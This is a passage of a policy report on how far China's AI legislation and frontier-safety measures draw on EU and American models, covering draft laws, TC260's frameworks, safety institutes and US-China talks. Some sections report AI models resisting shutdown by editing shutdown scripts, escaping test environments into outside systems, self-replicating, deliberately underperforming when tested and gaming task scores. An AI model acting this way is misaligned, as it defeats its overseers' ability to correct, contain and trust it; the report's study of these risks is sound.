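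The Nanjing draft sets out risk categories. It bans uses such as manipulating minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Its high-risk class includes AI used in courts, education, employment, finance and healthcare. The draft gives developers, providers, deployers and users separate duties, and it gives people affected by AI rights against them.

The two Chinese drafts from 2024, the CASS draft and the one by Zhang Linghan's group, leave officials more room to decide what is risky than the European AI Act does. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk under both the AI Act and the Nanjing draft. Under the CASS draft, its classification would depend on whether the regulator had put recruitment on its list. Under the Zhang group's draft, it would depend on whether officials thought the software had a significant enough effect on applicants' rights.

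### What the drafters took

The CASS team said in an interview for the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law* that it had consulted American, EU and British rules. It had drawn "to some extent" on the EU's risk-based classification of AI and its treatment of open source. This reaches the fourth step of evidence, because the drafters name their source.

They were equally specific about their Chinese sources. They took the labelling duty from the CAC's 2023 work on generative AI and drew on judgments of the Guangzhou Internet Court for their rule on intellectual property claims. Under that rule, a provider can avoid shared liability if it labels AI content, warns users against infringement, and has a complaints procedure and internal rules to protect intellectual property.

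The negative list departs from the AI Act. Companies would need official permission for activities on the list, whereas the Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems check their own compliance. For activities off the list, the system would be simpler and reduce the burden on new technology, as IAPP says. China had used negative lists for foreign investment since 2013 and was already making generative AI companies wait for approval. The drafters probably drew on one or both of these practices, though the interview doesn't say so.

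The draft by Zhang Linghan's group contains more visible traces of Chinese law:

- Its maximum fine, 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, is the same as in the Personal Information Protection Law. The AI Act's maximum is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.
- Its clause on training data closely repeats the one in the CAC's final rule on generative AI.
- Its chapter on critical AI follows China's 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure. Both even require operators to report a merger, division or dissolution and then deal with the system as officials direct.

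The drafters also knew the European material. *人工智能法* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), a symposium that also included Zhou Hui of CASS, notes that EU, American, Japanese and UNESCO documents address safe development. But the draft's exclusion of free, open-source AI goes well beyond the EU's. Read literally, it could exempt some of China's most capable models, because companies such as Moonshot publish theirs.

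The Nanjing draft combines the European and Chinese traditions in a single article. Most of the high-risk uses it lists also appear in the AI Act, but it adds AI capable of "social mobilization", a phrase from the CAC's rules on security assessments and algorithm filing. The overlap with the AI Act reaches only the second step of evidence for borrowing, because courts, schools and hospitals are obvious places to worry about AI and drafters could have listed them without a European model.

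A 2025 proposal by NPC deputies is closer to the European text. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reports that Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other deputies called for four classes: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with "transparency risks" and low-risk systems. The European Commission has long used nearly the same four classes to explain the AI Act. Regulators would be less likely to arrive independently at a separate class for transparency than at stricter rules for dangerous uses.

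### From a draft law to "healthy development"

The State Council's annual plans for 2023 and 2024 included preparing a draft AI law for the NPC's Standing Committee. In its 2025 plan, the State Council instead promised to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Zhang Linghan argued in Legal Daily that the change did not make the law less urgent, because other laws had also disappeared from annual plans and later passed. However, the new wording no longer committed the State Council to a single law.

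Officials meanwhile favoured "small-incision" lawmaking, their term for writing a narrow rule for each problem. Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, praised it at a press conference in May 2026 but also promised comprehensive AI legislation, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026). In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), the CASS scholar Zhi Zhenfeng defended starting with narrow rules because AI's uses vary so much between industries. Zhi would delay a unified law until legislators better understood the technology, its uses and how well current rules work.

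In October 2025, the Standing Committee added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, a smaller step than passing a general AI law. Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, computing power and training data, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk assessment and security supervision. It contains no European-style risk classes and, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) notes, no detailed duties for companies.

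The clause still matters for later rules because it gives the CAC and other agencies a statutory basis for supervising AI. The Party's 2014 decision on law requires such a basis for new duties. Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar whose article David Cowhig (2026) translated, also sees the clause as writing into law the principle of pursuing development and security together.

### Is there a date?

Official documents provide for research and drafting of AI legislation, but not for a vote. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, none of them on AI. It places AI among the "preparatory" projects, which the responsible bodies should research and draft promptly and the committee will review "as circumstances allow".

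The State Council's 2026 plan, published the same day in May, is more ambitious. It calls for faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation and on laws covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin, but gave no date.

No official document has scheduled a draft for 2027, though one is possible and some commentators expect it. Cowhig writes that legislators will discuss a draft that year and pass it then or in 2028. This forecast rests on an answer from ChatGPT, and Cowhig's question assumed that the NPC would pass the law the following year. The Standing Committee's 2027 plan will be better evidence. Its leaders approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, but the public did not see it until May 2026.

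### Did Europe's troubles put China off?

Chinese critics can use the AI Act as a warning. Wang Yi's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) reports complaints that the Act's strict risk classes make innovation harder for smaller firms. Two articles in Chinese state media argued in April 2026 that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The EU did not have standards ready by its own deadline, which makes that objection more persuasive.

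*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, goes further and criticises building a law around a list of risks. It argues that this approach neglects differences in what AI systems can do and where people use them. This criticism only partly applies to the AI Act, because its risk classes depend largely on use and it has separate rules for the most capable models.

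The EU's postponement is unlikely to have been the original reason the State Council dropped the draft law from its plan in May 2025, because the EU did not propose postponing its high-risk rules until that autumn. Earlier complaints about the Act could have influenced Chinese officials. Yet after the EU approved the delay in June 2026, the NDRC kept promising faster legislation. Critics of the Act also don't always oppose a general law. Wang Yi, who criticises lax American regulation as well, still wants an AI law with risk classes.

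Economic growth and competition with the United States explain more. The CAC loosened its generative AI rule in July 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and the NDRC then gained influence over AI policy. American policy has since added to the competitive pressure. Fudan University describes the White House's March 2026 legislative framework as a shift from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI towards "winning the AI race". Geopolitechs notes that the United States faces similar pressure from China, as some American companies have cited China's lack of a national AI law when arguing against strict rules at home.

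But worries about growth don't explain why China has no AI law, because a law can also help the industry. The CASS draft includes tax breaks, and the draft by Zhang Linghan's group promises public computing power and lets developers train models on copyrighted material under certain conditions. Economic worries also didn't stop the government from issuing binding rules on AI labels, ethics reviews and AI companions. Those worries better explain why officials preferred narrow rules, which they can revise without reopening a statute for the whole economy.

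Slow drafting is also normal for major Chinese laws. The antitrust law took 13 years to pass after it returned to the legislative agenda in 1994, and scholars first drafted the data protection law 16 years before the final version. An AI law has been in official plans only since 2023. The scholars disagree about whether to create a new regulator, which would take work from the CAC and several ministries. A dispute like the one over who would enforce the antitrust law could slow the AI law, although there is no public evidence of one so far.

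China would therefore probably have delayed a general law even if the AI Act had gone smoothly. Europe's difficulties have mainly made a close copy of it harder to defend, and Geopolitechs would be "genuinely surprised" to see the NPC adopt one. A general law seems more likely to start from Zhi's priorities. He wants to move algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, which would give the CAC's existing system more force whether or not legislators adopted European risk classes.

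## What has China taken from foreign work on frontier AI safety?

Foreign work has shaped how Chinese experts describe the dangers of frontier AI, and several Chinese safety bodies have foreign counterparts. China has adopted less of the foreign testing, and none of the resulting documents gives officials the power to block a dangerous model. Since China has no general AI law, the main official text on these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document that the committee TC260 has reissued every September since 2024.

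### Three versions of the framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the framework was meant to carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement among governments, companies and researchers. It sorted risks into flaws in the technology itself, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society.

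The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already covered weapons and loss of control, but only briefly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that version 1.0 mentioned AI giving malicious people knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and the extreme possibility of an AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control.

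Version 2.0, from 15 September 2025, went further on both subjects. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) calls its passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model involves knowledge with military uses. The drafters worried that terrorists could get such knowledge from models that look up outside documents while answering. One remedy was to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of the training data. That helps only partly, because these models can still look up things they never learned in training.

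To guard against loss of control, the drafters wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and they suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also warned that criminals could use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to train malicious models. In response, they proposed only assessing open-weight models more thoroughly.

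Version 2.0 also expanded the measures for developers. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 across a system's whole life, including being able to return to an earlier version during development and checking outside tools for security flaws before deployment. A new grading scheme ranked risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The preface says AI has begun to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework describes models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions, and agents that begin a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It has separate guidelines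 for developers, deployers, operators and users, and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

Some of TC260's priorities are distinctively Chinese. It calls innovation the "first priority" and counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

The framework isn't binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its guidance into standards and rules much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations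 to help write a standard on grading risks.

### Foreign evidence and Chinese wording

Foreign influence on the framework is easier to see in its evidence than in its remedies. A box in version 3.0 cites "industry reports" about three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models refused to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue a task.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
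- Some broke out of a test environment and entered a real outside system to improve their scores.

The box names no company or model, but American developers had reported similar behavior. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) cites reports by Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people or got around oversight. The third item resembles an incident mentioned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The drafters were probably using American material, but without a named source the evidence falls short of the fourth step.

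The wording on human control has clear Chinese precedents. In 2021, an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the Tsinghua University scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Xi Jinping used the same idea at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xiao reports that Xi asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for preventing abuse and malicious use. The fifth principle of version 3.0 repeats nearly the whole list, so the drafters almost certainly took that passage from the Party leadership.

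The source of the underlying concern is harder to identify. Singer and colleagues find it among Chinese technical experts from at least the late 2010s. In 2023, Chinese scientists joined Western ones in two public statements on extreme AI risk. Xue and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, also co-wrote an article in *Science* with Western researchers that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. The statements and the article came after the 2021 norms, so they can't explain why the norms existed, but they could help explain why officials later took the subject more seriously.

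### Three Chinese counterparts

| Chinese version | Foreign counterpart | What matches | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (February 2025) | British and American AI safety institutes (announced November 2023) | Attention to catastrophic risks and contact with institutes abroad | Its own model tests, staff and budget |
| Industry safety commitments (December 2024) | Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul (May 2024) | Much of the content | Enforcement, which Seoul also lacked |
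| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework (July 2025) | Western developers' frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's | A published plan for managing extreme risks | Authority over the companies that release most leading Chinese models |

The association has the best-documented foreign origin. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that Yao and another prominent scientist, Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called in July 2024 for a Chinese institute that could join the growing foreign network. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented the association as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. According to its launch document, other countries set up such bodies to speed up evaluation, research and standards. These were roughly the British institute's three original functions. The statements are evidence of the fourth step, at least for the idea of having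 an institute.

The association's structure came from other countries, or perhaps from Chinese politics. Canada, France and India had already divided the work among several existing organisations. China did the same, which let the government avoid choosing among rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai. Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget at the association in mid-2025, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* calls the association a "loose network" without a secretariat. The association's website was only in English.

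Some of its members do test models, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their evaluations check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. But Singer and colleagues say the quality of the testing is sometimes unclear.

Also, the Chinese organisations that know most about catastrophic risks have no power to block AI services. The CAC can keep a generative AI service off the market until it passes a safety assessment, but the tests mainly concern content. The British and American institutes have worked with AI companies to test their frontier models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities.

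China's industry commitments resemble the Seoul text more closely. In Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by MIIT, then released a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones. The resemblance and the dates don't prove that the alliance drew on the Seoul text, but Zhipu's signature shows that at least one Chinese company already knew it.

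No one enforces either set of promises. The Chinese companies renewed theirs in July 2025 under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers found that by October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed in Seoul had kept its promises, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, came closest to the Western practice of publishing a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's plan for testing a model for dangerous capabilities and responding to any it finds. The laboratory wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and also published results from its own risk tests. AI Frontiers says the tests build on "global best practices".

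A framework like Google DeepMind's covers the developer's own models. Google can revise its framework as its products change, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the third version, which it had reached by September 2025. The Shanghai laboratory can test a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, but it can't make either company delay a release. Its framework is therefore more useful as a method that others could adopt than as a restraint on China's frontier models.

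### Emergency plans and technical standards

The Party gave AI safety more political weight in July 2024, when its Central Committee called for a supervision system and placed the subject alongside major public safety issues such as pandemics. In April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official account of it included calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

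TC260 followed with guidelines on emergency response on 22 September 2025. AI Safety in China explains that they cover incidents involving harmful content, data leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks on AI systems. Companies grade an incident from level 4 to level 1, the most severe, by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be level 2, and large-scale misinformation that threatens national security would be level 1. Companies should prepare response teams, run drills and monitor their models. In an emergency, they may have to suspend a service or retrain a model, and they must report significant incidents to regulators.

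The guidelines have a strong domestic precedent in China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents, which they closely parallel. This also explains why they omit weapons and loss of control, though they refer briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks. A model that resisted shutdown would fit none of the three types unless it also, for example, leaked data or attacked a network.

TC260's newer working group on AI safety could fill such gaps. Zhou Bowen heads both the group and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so methods from the laboratory's framework have a direct route into national standards. The group discussed 16 proposed standards at a May 2026 meeting attended by more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

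Officials have also become more explicit about extreme risks. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. AI Safety in China also noted that less than a year earlier, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

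### What Chinese developers test and publish

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded in May 2026, Matt Sheehan said Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near" the level of the American laboratories. He thinks Chinese companies already spend so much effort on compulsory rules that they add little voluntary work, while American developers have historically faced few rules and focused on voluntary tests. If he is right, China's early start on binding AI rules has slowed its adoption of foreign safety practice.

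Much of the published testing comes from research institutes. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission. It put 21 language models in two situations, one where demand on a system suddenly rose and one where the model was about to lose some of its computing resources. The researchers checked whether each model decided it needed to act, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and confirmed that the copy had achieved its purpose. AI Safety in China reports that more than half the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The situations were artificial, so the result shows what these models might do under pressure but is weak evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

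Concordia AI, which runs a platform that evaluates models independently, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, so the two sets of results may not be fully comparable.

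Companies became more active on safety in the autumn. AI Safety in China lists a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and work by DeepSeek on agents that game the scoring of their tasks.

In October, the same newsletter reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's capacity for cyberattacks. Such a limit may not last once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. TC260 warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards.

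In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese experts including Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek urged companies to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. They also suggested a more cautious approach to the most capable models, because people could misuse open versions.

### Did Mythos change minds in Beijing?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software and quickly turn them into working attacks. Anthropic limited access because most of the flaws the model had found still needed to be fixed. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* compares Mythos's possible effect to that of the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents.

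People who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy gave Sheehan conflicting accounts of how seriously officials took Mythos. Some said officials saw it as the kind of cybersecurity problem they had handled for years. Others said officials seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state think tank, was among the more worried. In May, it cited Mythos as an example when it argued that AI's growing risks had become a global issue. It also cited the International AI Safety Report, a study led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio with Chinese experts among its advisers. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* adds that the think tank warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. These statements put the think tank at the fourth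 step, but they don't show that ministers shared its view.

Geopolitechs describes a more sceptical mood in unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts. Chinese participants were mainly interested in chip restrictions, content rules, filing and copyright. Some asked why the United States should lead the discussion of safety when it has no general AI law of its own. Others thought that Americans who worry about frontier AI should slow their own companies first.

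Americans disagree about why biological and chemical misuse worries Chinese officials less. Sheehan tentatively suggested that China feels less threatened than the United States by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, replied that the Party plans obsessively for the worst case. In his view, its officials had assumed that AI added little to what attackers could already do. Gewirtz's explanation fits later events better, because the regulator warned about AI and biology after models had improved, while nothing suggests that China's fear of foreign terrorists had changed.

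The September framework supports the view that Mythos, or the broader advance it represented, had some effect. Its cybersecurity passages alone would fit either of Sheehan's accounts, since officials worried only about hacking would still have wanted them. The warning about self-improving AI is better evidence of a broader worry. Xi's July speech is mixed evidence, because he gave safety a prominent place but also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, as the Sinica Podcast noted. A leadership badly frightened by Mythos would probably have been warier of letting anyone download a similar Chinese model.

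### The talks with Washington

The United States appears to have pushed hardest for talks. After a session in Geneva in May 2024, American participants complained that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials who didn't engage with frontier risks. The Trump administration was at first uninterested in a second session. Mythos changed that, and the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

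China said less about its own aims. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, complained in September that Beijing had published no clear agenda, which left the Americans to propose many of the topics. She suggested organising the talks around the International AI Safety Report's three categories: misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange testing methods and incident reports, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

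The first session had taken place by 24 September, when Roytburg (2026) reported on it during Xi's visit to Washington, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another meeting due by November. Xi called for joint efforts to prevent misuse and for human control over AI. But neither government agreed to slow development. According to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

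The incident channel could make the gap in TC260's emergency guidelines matter more. Chinese companies have instructions for reporting a data leak to their regulators, but no comparable instructions for reporting a model that escapes from a test. If one did escape, officials in Beijing might have nothing to pass on to Washington.

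## Does advanced AI lack a foreign template?

Foreign rules on frontier AI are detailed enough for China to adapt, but too new to show how well they work. The EU and three American states require developers of the most capable models to plan for catastrophic risks, though they mostly let the developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Chinese drafters could copy the planning requirement, but they couldn't yet learn much from its enforcement, and two of the state laws don't take effect until January 2027.

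### The case that China has nothing to copy

The argument has three steps:

1. Chinese regulators did well in fields where they could study a mature foreign regime.
2. Frontier AI has no mature foreign regime.
3. China's regulators must therefore invent their own rules, wait for someone else's, or improvise with the tools they have.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Yao Xu, who researches AI governance, makes a related argument in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao says many countries copied the GDPR because it came early and had moral authority, but they took three or four years to write their own versions. By then, the EU had begun to acknowledge problems in the original. Yao expects countries to stop copying European rules wholesale because AI is developing so quickly.

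Yao still thinks China can learn from Europe, and calls the AI Act's risk tiers "worth trying". Other Chinese researchers have also kept studying foreign AI law. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei's *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024) draws on the EU's experience to propose a Chinese law with general and specific parts. *人工智能监管政策与措施的国际比较及启示* (2024), by Wang Kaile and colleagues, draws lessons from EU, American and British policy. Both articles concern AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about rules for frontier AI.

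The first step of the argument overstates the influence of foreign templates. China's securities regulator had a mature American model for registering share offerings, but it still decides when companies can list. The European model of antitrust law didn't lead China to review the biggest mergers of state-owned companies. China also built a working system for regulating generative AI without a foreign template.

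That system began badly. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) recalls that some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. When officials began meeting companies about algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. After years of designing tests and reviewing the results, they understood it much better, and enforcement became more reasonable. China's best models had largely caught up with American ones by early 2025, though Sheehan doesn't credit the rules for that. Chinese regulators can evidently improvise a system that companies can tolerate, but their tests mostly look for forbidden content, so it is much less certain that they could improvise one that catches a dangerous model.

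### The foreign rules so far

The EU published its code of practice for models with "systemic risk" in July 2025. Developers who don't sign it must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steps. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a safety framework that covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer sorts these risks into tiers by measurable model capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached. The developer then estimates when its own models might pass the highest tier, which gives officials time to prepare.

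According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois use "the same core regulatory template". Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year.

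| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations | Safety framework, model evaluations, and incident reports within two days in the worst cases | 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
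| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
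| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Published framework, incident reports and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

Illinois's audit is the biggest difference among the states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has anything like it. In Illinois and New York, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California also lets certain employees sue a company that punishes them for reporting a danger.

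The federal accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors and that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

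Another federal measure is hard for Chinese drafters, or anyone else abroad, to copy because its framework isn't public. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models 30 days before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the programme's framework.

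Beyond these rules, governments agree more on what to regulate than on how. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty addressed the same functions in similar terms, but only the EU and South Korea both defined the models they covered and set a numerical trigger. China has several foreign designs to choose from, but it is not yet clear which will last.

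### A tool, a threshold and a record

A mature foreign regime gives regulators a tool, a threshold for using it, and a record of the results. In antitrust, China took the ban on abusing a dominant position from the EU and the market-share presumptions from Germany, and decades of European decisions showed how such cases turned out.

The tool for frontier AI is the safety framework. Its basic form is what the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky called an "if-then commitment," which requires a developer to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, so Chinese drafters have plenty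 of examples.

Foreign laws offer only a partial template for thresholds. The thresholds that determine which companies a law covers are numerical and easy to copy, though they differ between jurisdictions. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations is at three times the EU's threshold but only 30 per cent of the American states'. Deciding when a model is too dangerous to release is harder. California requires developers to explain how they decide that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold but doesn't set the threshold itself, so two companies with similar models could set very different thresholds and both comply.

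Developers can also weaken their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its framework and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. The policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that the danger could grow gradually and go unnoticed without firm thresholds. A Chinese regulator that copied a company's framework might adopt commitments that the company has since dropped.

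Foreign precedents offer the least on enforcement. California's law has been in force for less than a year, the EU has had the power to fine developers for only four months, and the other two state laws haven't taken effect. The voluntary promises made in Seoul in 2024 have a longer record, but eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish the frameworks they had promised.

Limited evidence of how foreign rules work has rarely stopped China from borrowing them, however. Its antitrust drafters knew little about how foreign rules worked in practice, and the first official draft of its data protection law appeared less than two and a half years after the GDPR took effect. If Chinese officials wanted a frontier AI rule, they could copy a foreign one before anyone knew how well it worked, though they would be more likely to copy a mistake.

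### How long does China usually wait?

China passed its antitrust law 117 years after the first major foreign one, but it regulated recommendation algorithms two years before the EU adopted its AI Act. The lag in the table is the year of the Chinese rule minus the year of the foreign statute, so a negative figure means China acted first. The last column shows how much the lag depends on the starting point.

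| Field | First major foreign statute | Chinese rule | Lag | Another way to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | US Sherman Act, 1890 | Anti-Monopoly Law, 2007 | 117 years | 50 years after the EU's founding treaty of 1957 |
| Securities | US Securities Act, 1933 | Securities Law, 1998 | 65 years | 8 years after Shanghai's exchange opened in 1990 |
| Personal data | GDPR, 2016 | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | 5 years | 26 years after the EU's 1995 directive |
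| AI | EU AI Act, 2024 | Rule on recommendation algorithms, 2022 | −2 years | More than 2 years after the AI Act, with no general Chinese AI law yet |

Much of the fall in these numbers, which seems to show China catching up with foreign regulators and then overtaking them, comes from the choice of dates. The People's Republic did not exist in 1890 or 1933, and for its first three decades it had a planned economy with little use for antitrust or securities law. The United States had a stock exchange for about 140 years before Congress passed the Securities Act. The five-year gap for personal data also leaves out the EU's 1995 directive.

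The AI row compares a departmental rule on one technology with a statute covering many uses of AI. The Carnegie Endowment makes the narrower claim that China was the first country with detailed, binding rules on some of the most common AI applications. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (2023) advised Western governments to learn from China, which had already settled questions they were still debating, such as whether to license generative AI services.

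Those Chinese rules did not address catastrophic risk. The EU adopted binding duties for the most capable AI models in 2024, and California followed in 2025. China still has none, which puts it two years behind the first major foreign law. In 2018, two years after the EU adopted the GDPR, Chinese legislators were just starting official work on their own data law. The current lag is therefore no reason to think that China has run out of foreign precedents.

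### Adding safety frameworks to the filing system

Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities in China, the United States and Britain, argue that China could require frontier safety frameworks by extending its existing rules. The title of an earlier version of their paper, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, reflects their strategy of presenting the Western framework as a way to carry out something China's leaders have already asked for.

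In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. One paper matches safety frameworks to the first two. A developer prepares by deciding which capabilities would require stronger protection, then monitors the danger by testing for those capabilities, much as seismologists watch for signs of an earthquake.

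The change would come at the point where a company files a new model:

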